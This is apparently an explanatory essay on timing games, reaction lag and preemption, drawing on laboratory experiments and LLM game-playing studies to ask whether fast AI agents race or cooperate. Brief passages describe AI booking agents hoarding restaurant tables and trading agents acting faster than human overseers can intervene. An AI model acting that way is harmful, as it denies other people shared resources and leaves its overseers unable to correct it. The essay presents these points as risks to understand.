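# Racing or cooperating: how competing AI agents behave as their reaction times shrink

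## Reaction time, preemption and waiting: the basic ideas

In many contests, the main choice is when to act. Suppose two software agents work for rival sellers, and each could open a shop in a new online market today. The market is still small, and both sellers would earn more if both agents waited for it to grow. But whichever agent opens first has all the customers until the other follows. This gives each agent a reason to open now, which gets stronger if it expects the other to open soon. Preemption means acting earlier than one would like in order to act before a rival.

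The same thing can happen with a shared resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, gives the low-stakes example of an automated assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, each assistant has to book before the others do, and people who would have been happy to decide that evening find nothing free. Users would probably all be better off if the assistants held back.

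Software can notice and respond to a rival's move far faster than a person can. This speed could make restraint easier or harder. The evidence comes from AI agents, pricing programs, trading firms and people in laboratories, and understanding it requires a few ideas from game theory.

### Timing games

In a timing game, each player chooses when to take an action, usually an irreversible one, and its payoff depends on when it and the others act. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, divide the usual models into two kinds by how a player's payoff changes when more of the others act before it. In a preemption game, the player does worse. Their example is "Grab-the-Dollar", in which a player can take the money on the table or wait one more period while the pot grows by one unit. Each player wants a bigger pot but also wants to be the one who takes it. In a war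 of attrition, a player does better when more of the others act first. For example, when two animals fight over a carcass, fighting harms both and the first to give up loses, so each wants the other to give up first.

The first-mover advantage is the extra payoff from moving before a rival instead of at the same time or later. A game has a second-mover advantage when moving later gives a higher payoff.

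A first-mover advantage does not necessarily make anyone richer. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on when two competing firms invest, restates Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's classic 1985 result that firms compete to lead until leading is worth no more than following. In an invented example, launching a product in month 12 brings the leader 60 and the follower 20. Either firm would rather launch in month 11 and take 56 than risk ending up with 20. The same reasoning applies to month 10 and to earlier months, until the launch is so early that the leader also gets only 20. Launching too early has then wiped out the other 40, a loss economists call rent dissipation.

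Some games fit neither description. If a radio station gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller, nobody wants to ring first or last. Park and Smith show that listeners wait for a while and then ring in a sudden rush, sooner than they would ideally like. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) models a contest in which moving second brings a higher income for a time, but the last to move incurs a penalty. Smirnov and Wait (2021), in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage*, prove that players can preempt each other even when the follower earns more at every date. Who gains from going first is therefore a good but imperfect guide to behaviour.

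### Reaction lag, latency and inertia

An agent's reaction lag is the time between a rival's move and the earliest moment the agent can respond. Latency is only the time a machine or network takes to receive information, decide and have its action registered. A pricing program with a latency of ten milliseconds still has a reaction lag of up to a day if it checks its competitors' prices once a day.

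Latency is often the larger part of the problem for AI agents. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) built video games that keep running while a model decides what to do. They distinguish the wait for a response from the time until the action takes effect, which can be longer. In one recorded game of Snake, the board advanced every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 milliseconds to answer, so the snake had already moved when the model's chosen turn took effect. Mean response times were below one second for "decision models", which only score a list of options, and about 19 seconds for GPT-6.1-sol, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

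A reaction time of 19 seconds is slow in a game that lasts a minute, where it takes up almost a third of the game, but fast in one that lasts a day, where it takes up about one part in 4,500. Inertia is the reaction lag divided by the length of the whole game, so an inertia of 0.05 means that a twentieth of the game passes before an agent can respond to another's move. If everything in a contest, including the agents' reactions, ran ten times slower and total payoffs stayed the same, no agent would have a reason to play differently. The temptation to move early depends on the share of the total payoff that an agent can collect before others respond.

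This ratio works well when payoffs accrue fairly evenly, but it can mislead when they don't. If a whole hour's profit changes hands in one second, a reaction that takes one second is much too late, even though it takes up very little of the hour. The lag therefore has to be compared with the profit at stake during it, as well as with the total length of time.

### Two meanings of "faster"

"Agents are getting faster" can mean that all of them react sooner (common speed) or that one now reacts sooner than the rest (relative speed). These two changes have quite different effects.

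When two agents are both holding back, the one that moves first might gain 10 per second until the other responds. Alternatively, it might win a one-off prize of 10, however quickly the other responds.

| Reaction lag of both agents | Gain before the rival answers | Prize for moving first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 10 |
| 1 second | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 seconds | 0.01 | 10 |

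The gain in the middle column shrinks in proportion to the lag. The prize does not shrink at all.

Breaking ranks also leads to a later loss, because the rival's answer ends the period of restraint. Suppose that after the answer each agent earns 2 per second less than before, until the game is over. With *R* seconds left and a reaction lag of *d* seconds, the agent that breaks ranks gains 10*d* and then loses 2(*R* − *d*), so it comes out ahead only if *R* is less than 6*d*. That means the last six seconds of the game if the lag is one second, and the last 0.6 seconds if the lag is a tenth of a second. With the prize of 10 added, the agent comes out ahead whenever *R* is less than 6*d* + 5, which includes the last five seconds however quickly its rival can answer. If the first move ends the game, there is no later loss, and the incentive to move first depends only on the prize.

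Who gets the prize depends mainly on relative speed. If two equally fast agents both try for it, each wins half the time, which is worth 5 on average. Making both ten times faster doesn't change that average. But if one gets ahead by a thousandth of a second, it collects 10 every time and the other gets nothing. Each agent should therefore be willing to pay up to 5 for even a tiny lead, but if both pay, they are equally fast again and have each lost what they paid. A similar effect seems to matter in real markets. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, attribute large differences in trading firms' performance to differences in relative latency. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, make a similar point about AI models playing a shooting game against one another, where delay alters the balance between opponents as well as each model's own play.

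When an agent's gain lasts only until its rival responds, how long the gain lasts depends on the rival's reaction time, not the agent's own. An agent that speeds up its own reactions therefore reduces its rival's temptation to seek such a gain but leaves its own temptation unchanged.

Faster decisions are also usually worse. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes this trade-off for language models. Smaller or more compressed models answer sooner but tend to answer worse, and both speed and quality matter in a live contest.

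### Equilibrium, and how waiting unravels

To predict what players will do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The idea goes back to Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of an industry in which no firm can raise its profit by changing only its own output.

This definition allows some equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose an agent threatens to give its goods away for a year if a rival enters its market, and the rival stays out. Neither gains by changing course, so this is an equilibrium. But if the rival did enter, a year of free goods would hurt the agent more than sharing the market, so the agent would have no reason to carry out its threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player gain by deviating at any point the game could reach, including points it never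 reaches when everyone follows the plan.

The usual way to find one is backward induction. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines this as finding the best choice at the last moves of the game, taking those choices as given, and working back towards the start. For example, two sellers set prices on each of three days. If both keep prices high, each earns 5 that day. If only one undercuts, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both undercut, each earns 2.

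- On day 3 nothing comes afterwards, so undercutting is better whatever the other does: 8 beats 5, and 2 beats 1.
- On day 2 both sellers know that day 3 will go badly in any case. Good behaviour today cannot buy anything tomorrow, so both undercut.
- On day 1 the same reasoning applies again.

Each seller ends with 6 instead of 15. Restraint has unravelled from the end.

Faster reactions do not help here, at least not on paper. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, point out that the most obvious way to model a game in continuous time is to fix a minimum reaction time and cut the game into stages of that length. An inertia of 0.05 gives 20 stages, and an inertia of 0.001 gives 1,000. But a thousand stages still include a last one, and the unravelling starts there just as it did on day 3. If the players know when the game ends and reason exactly, a microsecond's lag is as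 fatal to restraint as an hour's. (If they don't know which stage is the last, the argument has nowhere to start, and restraint can survive among patient players.)

This prediction is rather fragile, because it holds only if players chase every last fraction of a point. An epsilon-equilibrium is less strict, requiring only that no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy. Friedman and Oprea draw on work by the economist Roy Radner to show how much difference this makes. Suppose the example lasts 300 days, and one seller keeps prices high until the last day unless the other undercuts first. If the other seller undercuts earlier, the patient seller earns 5 instead of 8 the day before, because it didn't undercut first, and 1 instead of 2 on the day it is undercut. It loses 4 points in total, whichever day the other picks, or little more than a hundredth of a point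 per day. Undercutting on day 1 against a seller who would have held out to the last day loses almost 900 points. A player who is unsure of the other's plans, or who doesn't care about hundredths of a point, can reasonably wait.

Shorter lags fit more stages into the same period, so the loss from waiting too long shrinks in proportion to the lag, as in the table. This makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because undercutting from the start remains an equilibrium. The number of competitors also matters. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009) shows that firms content with nearly optimal responses can sustain a cartel when their industry lasts long relative to the number of firms. With many firms and a short life, every equilibrium in nearly optimal responses is close to ordinary competition.

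Theorists have also studied the limit in which the lag is zero. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as an infinitely fine grid and link the equilibria of continuous-time games to epsilon-equilibria on very fine grids. Bergin and Macleod (1993), in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*, find that the set of equilibria can be very large.

### Two opposing expectations

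One expectation is that faster reactions favour restraint. This assumes conditional cooperation, in which agents cooperate as long as the other side does and answer a defection with a defection. The sooner they answer, the less a defection earns. But restraint that benefits the agents may be bad for everyone else. Friedman and Oprea open with the case of airlines, which in the early 1990s got a computerised system for changing fares quickly and watching their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to 2 billion dollars.

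The opposite expectation is that speed makes agents race. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two sides that fear a first strike from each other can be led to strike first themselves. Each has some reason to strike because the other might, and knowing that the other has the same reason makes both more afraid. If a first strike disables the victim, reacting quickly helps little, and faster weapons mainly shorten the warning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* extends the worry to software. Competition pushes traders towards agents that act much faster than their human overseers, who then have less chance to intervene when something goes wrong. The survey also mentions "commitment races", in which each side might hurry to commit to a course of action before the other does.

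These views lead to different predictions. If the prospect of a quick response encourages agents to hold back, they should wait longer as reaction times shrink, and moving first should bring less advantage. If the first mover is still rewarded however fast rivals respond, shortening everyone's reaction time should do little to slow the race, and agents should keep spending resources to be slightly faster than each other.

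## A market-entry experiment with and without reaction delays

A person playing a game on a computer needs about half a second to respond to an opponent, so an ordinary experiment cannot show what people do when the reaction lag is zero. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, solved this problem by pausing the game clock whenever a player moved. The opponent could then think for several seconds and still respond at the same moment of game time. Calford and Oprea ran the same game with no lag, with lags of different sizes, and with time divided into steps. The players were university students, not software, but the experiment varied the reaction lag without changing the payoffs, which is rarely possible in real markets.

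### The game

Two players each decide when to enter a market in a game that runs from time 0 to time 1. Entry is final. Players who share the market earn at a rate *D* = 2.4, while a player who has it alone earns at a higher rate, *F* = 4. A player who enters second takes a lasting cut in earnings, which is set by *S* = 2.16 and grows with the time the rival spent alone. The reason to wait is that being in the market also has a cost, which rises with the square of the time spent there at a rate *c* = 1.

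With one unit worth 100 points, a player's payoff is:

- *D*(1 − *t*)/2 − *c*(1 − *t*)² if both enter at time *t*;
- *D*(1 − *u*)/2 + *F*(*u* − *t*)(3 − *u*)/2 − *c*(1 − *t*)² if the player enters at *t* and the rival follows at *u*;
- *D*(1 − *u*)/2 − *S*(*u* − *t*)(1 − *u*)/2 − *c*(1 − *u*)² if the rival enters at *t* and the player follows at *u*.

When both players enter together at time *t*, each gets a payoff of 1.2(1 − *t*) − (1 − *t*)², which equals 0.36 − (0.4 − *t*)². The best joint entry time, *t*\*, is therefore 1 − *D*/4*c* = 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4, which gives each player 36 points. Entering together at time 0 gives each player 20.

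Suppose the game lasts ten seconds and both players plan to enter at four seconds. One enters half a second early, and the other takes half a second to respond, so it enters at four seconds as planned. The leader gets almost 56 points and the follower about 33.

The leader's bonus and the follower's penalty both depend on *u* − *t*, the time the leader has the market alone. Both disappear if the follower enters at the same moment as the leader. There is no fixed prize for being first, so the leader's advantage lasts only until the rival enters.

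### What exact equilibrium predicts

When time is divided into steps, both players choose at each step whether to enter, and neither sees the other's choice until the step is over. If both plan to enter at time 0.4, either can gain by entering one step sooner. The same reasoning rules out waiting until any other later time, as it did for the two sellers setting prices. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, both players enter at time 0 and get 20 points, however short the steps are.

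Now let each player answer at the very moment the other enters. A player who jumps in at 0.3 finds the rival entering at 0.3 too, and each gets 35 points instead of 36. Trying to preempt is now pointless, and so is guarding against it. Any joint entry time from 0 to 0.4 is an equilibrium. (Time 0 remains one of them because a player whose rival enters at once can only lose by staying out.)

Simon and Stinchcombe, who devised an earlier version of this game, argued that players should settle on entering at 0.4. They reached this result by removing weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They first removed strategies that respond late to a rival's entry, since responding late never helps. When both players respond immediately, planning to enter before 0.4 never beats planning to enter at 0.4. The two plans give the same result if the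 rival enters very early, and the earlier plan earns less if the rival is patient.

Any lag above zero brings the unravelling back. A player can enter one lag before the rival's planned time and have the market to itself until the rival reacts, so no planned time after 0 is stable. In exact equilibrium, each player can therefore lose 16 of the 36 points when the lag rises from zero to one microsecond, but loses nothing more when it rises from one microsecond to five seconds.

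### Instant answers and small gains

"At the very moment" is hard to define in continuous time, which has no next or previous moment. Even a simple instruction such as "do what I did last time" has no clear meaning. Simon and Stinchcombe allow only strategies that lead to the same outcome in the limit, whichever sequence of finer and finer time grids one uses. Bergin and Macleod instead give strategies some inertia and let it shrink towards zero. Rosu (2020), in *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time*, builds on their approach and adds "layered times", which stop the clock so that several stages of a game can take place at one moment, much as the laboratory freeze stops a real clock.

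Both older theories also explain why the jump at zero may not matter much in practice. Simon and Stinchcombe proved that, under weak conditions, given any subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous time and any positive epsilon, every sufficiently fine grid has an epsilon-equilibrium within epsilon of that equilibrium. They also proved that if epsilon-equilibria on ever finer grids converge to some continuous-time strategies as epsilon shrinks to zero, those strategies are an exact equilibrium. Bergin and Macleod proved a similar result for lags. Strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous time exactly when the strategies with inertia that converge to them are epsilon-equilibria, with epsilon going to zero.

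In the entry game, the relevant epsilon is the gain from preempting the other player. Let *d* be the inertia, and suppose both players plan to enter at *u*. If one player enters at *u* − *d* instead, that player gets 1.2(1 − *u*) + 2*d*(3 − *u*) − (1 − *u* + *d*)². Subtracting the payoff from joint entry at *u* leaves a gain of 4*d* − *d*², or 100*d*(4 − *d*) points, regardless of the planned entry time. The gain is almost 20 points at an inertia of 0.05 and about 0.7 points at 0.0018.

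Players who ignore gains below 5 points would therefore still enter immediately if inertia were above about 0.0125. With less inertia, they could wait and enter together at any time up to 0.4.

### Stopping the clock

Each game in the standard version lasted 60 seconds. Two dots, one for each player, moved along a hill-shaped curve showing what both would get if they entered at that moment. Players entered by pressing the space bar. According to the instructions in Calford and Oprea's *Supplement to "Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty"* (2017), entering together earned 20 points at the start and about 36 after 24 seconds.

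In the version without a lag, the clock froze for five seconds as soon as one player entered. If the other player pressed the space bar during the freeze, the software treated the two entries as simultaneous. Five seconds is about ten times the usual reaction time, so nobody had to hurry. In the step-by-step version, the 60 seconds had 16 grid points, four seconds apart, and the screen showed an entry only after the step had ended.

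Because the experimenters couldn't change people's reflexes, they varied the speed of the game. Without the freeze, a game lasted 10, 60 or 280 seconds. Calford writes in a blog post, *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, that reactions took about half a second in all three versions. That lag was about 5% of the fastest game and about 0.2% of the slowest.

The 274 students who took part earned $26.68 each on average. Each session had 30 games, and the software randomly matched every player with a new anonymous opponent for each game. Players couldn't build a reputation or take revenge from one game to the next, so any patience had to come from the game itself.

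In both the frozen and the step-by-step versions, over 95% of followers entered at the first opportunity, as the theory assumes.

### How long the players waited

The table shows the gain from entering one lag (or one step) before a rival's planned time, the entry times possible in exact equilibrium, and the median time players chose. A player whose rival enters first never reveals their own planned time, so the medians for the continuous-time games are estimates that correct for this.

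| Version of the game | Inertia | Gain from preempting (points) | Exact equilibrium | Median entry time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, in steps | 0.067 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 60 seconds | 0.008 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 280 seconds | 0.0018 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 60 seconds, with freeze | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.392 |

Exact equilibrium predicts behavior well at both ends of the table but not in between. With steps, almost everyone entered at the first opportunity, and with the freeze, almost everyone waited until very close to 0.4. In the 280-second game, players could in principle preempt each other just as in the ten-second game, yet the typical player waited about 91 seconds. Two players who entered together then would get about 35 points each, compared with 20 in exact equilibrium. Even in the 60-second game, joint entry at the median time was worth more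 than 31 points.

Small stakes could explain why players waited, but not why the median climbs steadily as the lag shrinks. Average earnings suggest that a point was worth a few cents at most, so preempting in the slowest game gained a player perhaps two cents. Epsilon-equilibrium allows players to ignore a gain that small, but it permits immediate entry as well as waiting, so it doesn't predict the steady climb.

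### Uncertainty and regret

Calford and Oprea attribute the gradual change to strategic uncertainty, which means that players do not know what their opponents plan to do. For example, a player in the 60-second game might be choosing between entering now and waiting for 0.4, while ready to respond if the opponent enters first.

At the start of the game, a player who holds out risks 0.2 points to gain 12. If the opponent enters at once, the player gets 19.8 points instead of 20, and if the opponent also holds out, the player gets 36 instead of 24. After twelve seconds, the player has already gained most of the benefit of waiting, and holding out longer risks 0.39 points to gain 0.35. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to enter or hold out should therefore enter at about this time.

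In the ten-second game, a player who enters at the start against a patient opponent earns 43.5 points, compared with 36 if both hold out. Entering at the start is the better of the two options whatever the opponent does. This comparison is much simpler than reasoning backwards through every possible moment, and it would have led students to the same choice. The sharp drop in waiting in the fastest game therefore doesn't show that they reasoned backwards.

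Entering becomes the better choice at time 0, 0.198, 0.308 and 0.4 in the 10-second, 60-second, 280-second and frozen games, respectively. These times are all close to the medians in the table.

They also tried decision rules that need no estimate of the opponent's intentions. The most successful was minimax regret, which picks the entry time that minimizes the player's largest possible regret. Regret is how much more the player could have earned by knowing the opponent's plan in advance.

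A player regrets entering too early most when the opponent would have waited until 0.4, because the player could have waited almost as long and still entered first. With entry time *t* and inertia *d* (the reaction lag), this regret is 100(0.4 − *t* − *d*)² points. A player regrets entering too late most when the opponent enters one lag earlier, because the player could have entered one lag before the opponent. This regret is 100*d*(4.28 + 0.92*t* − 2*d*) points. The best compromise is the entry time at which the two regrets are equal. In the 60-second game, that time is about 0.2, and each regret is about 3.7 points.

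For the ten-second game, the rule gives immediate entry because the regret from being late is larger even at the start. For the 280-second game, it gives 0.31, or 0.4 with the freeze. The gap between the result and 0.4 is roughly proportional to the square root of the lag, so halving the gap requires cutting the lag to about a quarter.

Two other rules did less well. One assumes the opponent is equally likely to enter at any time up to 0.4 and picks the best response. It also predicts later entry as the lag shrinks, but fits the medians less closely. The other, maximin, picks the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is always an opponent who enters at once, so maximin predicts immediate entry in every version with a lag. In the 60-second game, a player following maximin gives up the chance of 36 points to avoid losing 0.2.

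Experience did not push players towards exact equilibrium, except in the ten-second game, where the regret-based prediction is the same as the equilibrium. The worst regrets come from opponents who might have waited. Playing more games does little to rule out such opponents, because a player who enters at 0.2 never finds out whether the opponent would have waited until 0.4.

Calford and Oprea adopted the regret explanation after seeing their main results, which weakens the case for it, but they also had evidence from a "low temptation" version of the games. In this version, they cut *F*, the profit from having the market alone, from 4 to 1.4. In the step-by-step game, this reduces the gain from entering one step before 0.4 from 26 points to 3.7. Exact equilibrium still requires immediate entry, while minimax regret moves the entry time from 0 to 0.2. The observed median entry time also moved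 from 0 to 0.2. With the freeze, where neither theory predicts a change, it stayed at about 0.4. Calford and Oprea had designed the low-temptation games to test epsilon-equilibrium, so the result is better evidence than a formula fitted to old data, though not quite a prediction made in advance. Minimax regret also matches the times at which cooperation ended in Friedman and Oprea's real-time prisoner's dilemmas.

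In the low-temptation games, a smaller reward for being alone in the market also encouraged waiting, as faster reactions did, without changing how quickly anyone could respond.

### Would software wait?

Some of the reasons for human patience might not apply to a program. A program can pursue a gain of a thousandth of a point as readily as a gain of 20 points. Suppose two programs play the 60-second game, each with a reaction lag of one millisecond. Entering one millisecond before the other's planned time gains a program less than a hundredth of a point. If each program has access to the other's plan and always takes the exact best reply, they will still undercut each other, a millisecond at a time, through about 24,000 steps. Both end up entering at the start, and each loses 16 points. Exact equilibrium should predict the behavior of programs like these correctly.

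But a program that calculates exactly may still be unsure of its rival's plan, and when it enters then depends heavily on the rule it uses to handle that uncertainty. With a one-millisecond lag, minimax regret has it wait about 23.5 seconds, almost the ideal 24, while maximin has it enter immediately. A developer might well choose maximin because it sounds cautious, but in this game it produces a race however short the lag. An exact best reply to a wide spread of possible entry times usually involves waiting. So the epsilon explanation doesn't apply to exact software, but strategic uncertainty can, as long as the programs cannot read or reliably predict each other's plans. These are calculations rather than experimental results, and no programs competed in Calford and Oprea's study.

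People may also be patient because they lose track of time. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, in *Time Flies*, suggest that people cooperate in fast games partly because they do not know exactly where in the game they are. In their example, each player gets 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A player wants to defect only in the last round, but is equally likely to act one round early, on time or one round late. Acting on time gains 1. Acting early gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in the next, after the other player retaliates. Acting late changes nothing because the game is over. On average the player loses by trying to defect, so it is better to cooperate throughout.

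This effect disappears if the opponent knows the time perfectly, as a program with an accurate clock more or less would. It seems to explain the entry game less well than strategic uncertainty does. The students could see the remaining time on their screens. A given error in judging that time is also a larger share of a ten-second game than of a 280-second one, yet they waited longest in the slowest game.

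So far, most language models do not appear to reason backwards exactly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, among other tests, in ten-round games whose length they knew. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exact equilibrium is to defect in every round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, which fits backward induction for the last round but not for the earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. This matches the exact equilibrium, but a model that treated each round as a separate game would behave the same way.

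Smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed even less sign of reasoning backward from the final round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had them play a ten-round game in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People usually pay in less as the rounds go by. The models kept their contributions flat or raised them, and did not cut them in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last.

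It is risky to infer from this how current language-model agents would play the entry game. Both studies tested older models and set no time limit on moves. Dispositions also vary a lot between model generations. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. Whether a model preempts for a tiny gain may depend more on its training than on its speed.

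Calford and Oprea are fairly optimistic about automation. They say automated trading and search agents are helping to shorten reaction lags, and they expect behaviour in more and more settings to resemble their zero-lag game, even if lags never quite vanish. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, Calford places high-frequency trading close to that limit and house buying, where an answer can take days, at the other extreme. The experiment supports their expectation for competitors that react about equally fast and whose lead is worth less the sooner the other follows. Trading does not always meet those conditions, because a program that buys the last cheap share keeps it however quickly the others respond.

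## The prisoner's dilemma played in real time

Entry was final in Calford and Oprea's game, but agents can reverse many competitive moves. A seller that cuts its price can raise it again a minute later, and an agent that breaks a truce can offer to restore it. Friedman and Oprea studied this kind of contest with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who could switch between cooperating and defecting as often as they liked.

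### Three versions of the same minute

In each 60-second game, two anonymous players earned points, worth five cents each, at a rate that depended on what both were doing at that moment. Two players who cooperated for the whole minute earned 10 points each, and two who defected throughout earned *y* each. While only one defected, the defector earned *x* points per minute and the cooperator earned nothing. The game was a prisoner's dilemma because *x* was above 10 and *y* was between 0 and 10, so a player always earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected.

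Friedman and Oprea used four pairs of payoffs, with *x* at 14 or 18 and *y* at 4 or 8. After every game, the software randomly matched players with new opponents. It also randomly set each player's starting choice, so only about a quarter of pairs began with both players cooperating.

The three versions differed only in how often players could respond to each other. In the one-choice version, players learned their opponent's choice only after the minute ended, and only their last choice counted. Another version split the minute into eight subperiods of 7.5 seconds and showed the opponent's choice at the end of each. In the continuous version, the screen showed every switch within 50 milliseconds, so the reaction lag was essentially the player's own reaction time.

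Once players had some experience, the median pair mutually cooperated for none of the minute in the one-choice version, 25% of it with eight subperiods and 89% of it in continuous time. Exact equilibrium predicts constant defection in all three versions. With eight subperiods, many pairs never cooperated, but about a third cooperated for at least three quarters of the game.

### The cost of waiting too long

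To explain the high cooperation rate in continuous time, Friedman and Oprea adapted Radner's 1986 argument, which also underlies the example of two sellers who compete for 300 days. Let the game last from time 0 to time 1, and let *d* be the inertia. Suppose each player plans to cooperate until a chosen time and then defect, but if the other player defects first, responds by defecting after a lag of *d*.

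If the rival plans to defect at time *u*, the best reply is to defect one lag earlier, at *u* − *d*. This earns:

10(*u* − *d*) + *xd* + *y*(1 − *u*)

A player who never defects first cooperates until *u*, earns nothing for one lag while the rival defects, and then earns *y* until the end:

10*u* + *y*(1 − *u* − *d*)

The difference is (*x* + *y* − 10)*d*. As in the sellers' example, it does not depend on when the rival plans to defect, so a player who waits too long never loses more than this. A player who defects a time *z* before the rival would have loses (10 − *y*)(*z* − *d*) compared with the best reply, if *z* is longer than the lag. When the lag is short, full patience is therefore nearly a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the rival does.

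The median player took 0.62 seconds to answer a defection, about a hundredth of the one-minute game. Under the hardest payoffs, *x* = 18 and *y* = 8, a player with a lag of 0.01 loses at most 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 points by waiting too long, which is less than a cent. With eight subperiods, the lag is 0.125 and the maximum loss rises to 2 points. Cooperating for the whole minute earns only 2 points more than defecting throughout, so a patient player risks losing as much as cooperation could gain.

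The same comparison explains why the payoffs mattered so much with eight subperiods. When *x* = 14 and *y* = 4, a patient player risks 1 point for a possible gain of 6, and the median cooperation rate was 75%. When *x* = 18 and *y* = 4, the player risks 1.5 points for the same possible gain, and the median rate was 50%. When *y* = 8, the player risks at least 1.5 points for a possible gain of only 2, and the median pair never cooperated.

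If the two players react at different speeds, a patient player's loss has two parts. It forgoes (*x* − 10) times the *rival's* lag by not defecting first, and loses *y* times its *own* lag by briefly cooperating with a defector. Suppose two students are playing with the hardest payoffs, and a program that reacts instantly replaces one of them. The remaining student can no longer gain by defecting first, and the program no longer loses anything when the student does. The most either side can lose by being patient falls by half, to 0.08 points.

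### From a bound to a prediction

A small cost makes patience reasonable but is not enough to predict how long people will cooperate. To predict that, Friedman and Oprea assumed that the times at which players plan to defect are spread evenly between some earliest moment and the end of the game, and that planning to defect at any of these times does no worse on average than never defecting first.

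Compared with never defecting first, defecting at time *s* gains about *xd* but gives up 10 − *y* for every unit of time that the rival would have kept cooperating. It breaks even if the average rival would have held out for another *xd*/(10 − *y*). With an even spread, the average rival defects halfway between the earliest moment and the end, so the earliest moment is 2*xd*/(10 − *y*) before the end. Cooperation stops when the first of the two players defects. The median time at which this happens, which is also the predicted cooperation rate, is:

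1 − √2 *xd*/(10 − *y*)

For *x* = 18 and *y* = 8, the formula predicts cooperation for 1 − 0.127, or about 87%, of the game at a lag of 0.01. At a lag of 0.125, the amount to subtract is 1.59, more than the whole game, so the formula predicts no cooperation.

| *x* | *y* | Continuous: predicted | Continuous: observed | Eight subperiods: predicted | Eight subperiods: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
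| 14 | 4 | 96.7% | 93.1% | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 18 | 4 | 95.8% | 89.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.1% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

The fit is good, but Friedman and Oprea worked out the formula after seeing these results. They then ran new sessions to test it, using *x* = 18 and *y* = 4 and dividing the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 subperiods, and cooperation rates of 47%, 72%, 86% and 93% with 8, 15, 30 and 60. With 2 or 4 subperiods, the median pair did not cooperate. With more subperiods, the cooperation rate rose almost in a straight line as the lag shrank and stayed close to the predictions. With 60, it was not far from the rate in continuous time. Every player in these sessions played all six versions, so the same people changed their behaviour as the lag changed.

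This is strong evidence that the lag itself matters, but weaker evidence about how the players reasoned, because the formula describes only one of many families of epsilon-equilibria, and minimax regret also fits the original data.

### What the players did

In the continuous version, 95% of the pairs that did not start out cooperating eventually did, after a median of 2.9 seconds. Usually one player switched to cooperation first and the other followed. With *y* = 8, a player who offers to cooperate for a second without an answer loses about 0.13 points, or less than a cent. With eight subperiods, the player loses a full point. Fast reactions therefore reduced what a player could lose by starting to cooperate, in addition to making it unprofitable to break cooperation.

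In almost half of the cases, nobody broke off cooperation before the end. Another 30% had a single break, typically with less than three seconds left. The remaining players defected more than once, often to test briefly whether the opponent was paying attention. In one game, a player defected after 35 seconds, the opponent followed in under a second, and the first player soon went back to cooperating. The opponent followed again, and they cooperated until two or three seconds before the end, when the first player defected for the last time. That player earned 9.50 points and the opponent 9.60, so the tests gained the player nothing.

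These breaks in cooperation rarely led to lasting conflict. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases, and the other player was first in 16%. Both players kept defecting in fewer than 2% of cases. John Nash had expected something like this in the 100-round game that Merrill Flood described in 1952. He predicted conditional cooperation "with a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

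A few players exploited their opponent's reaction time. One switched to defection and back before the opponent could respond, gained a fraction of a cent, then repeated this many times within six seconds. The player stopped when the opponent defected in return. This was too rare among the students to matter much, but an agent that reacted far faster than its rival could do it throughout a game, unless the rival responded with punishments that outlasted the defections.

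### When players do not know when the game will end

The students knew exactly when each game would end. If they reasoned backwards from that moment, hiding it should have helped them cooperate. Random endings usually do help in experiments with separate rounds. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues tested this in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015) with 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point per second, and mutual defection earned nothing. A lone defector earned 2 points per second while the other player lost 2. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and others ended at random, after 20 or 60 seconds on average.

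| Length of game | Known end: mean (median) time cooperating | Random end: mean (median) time cooperating |
|---|---|---|
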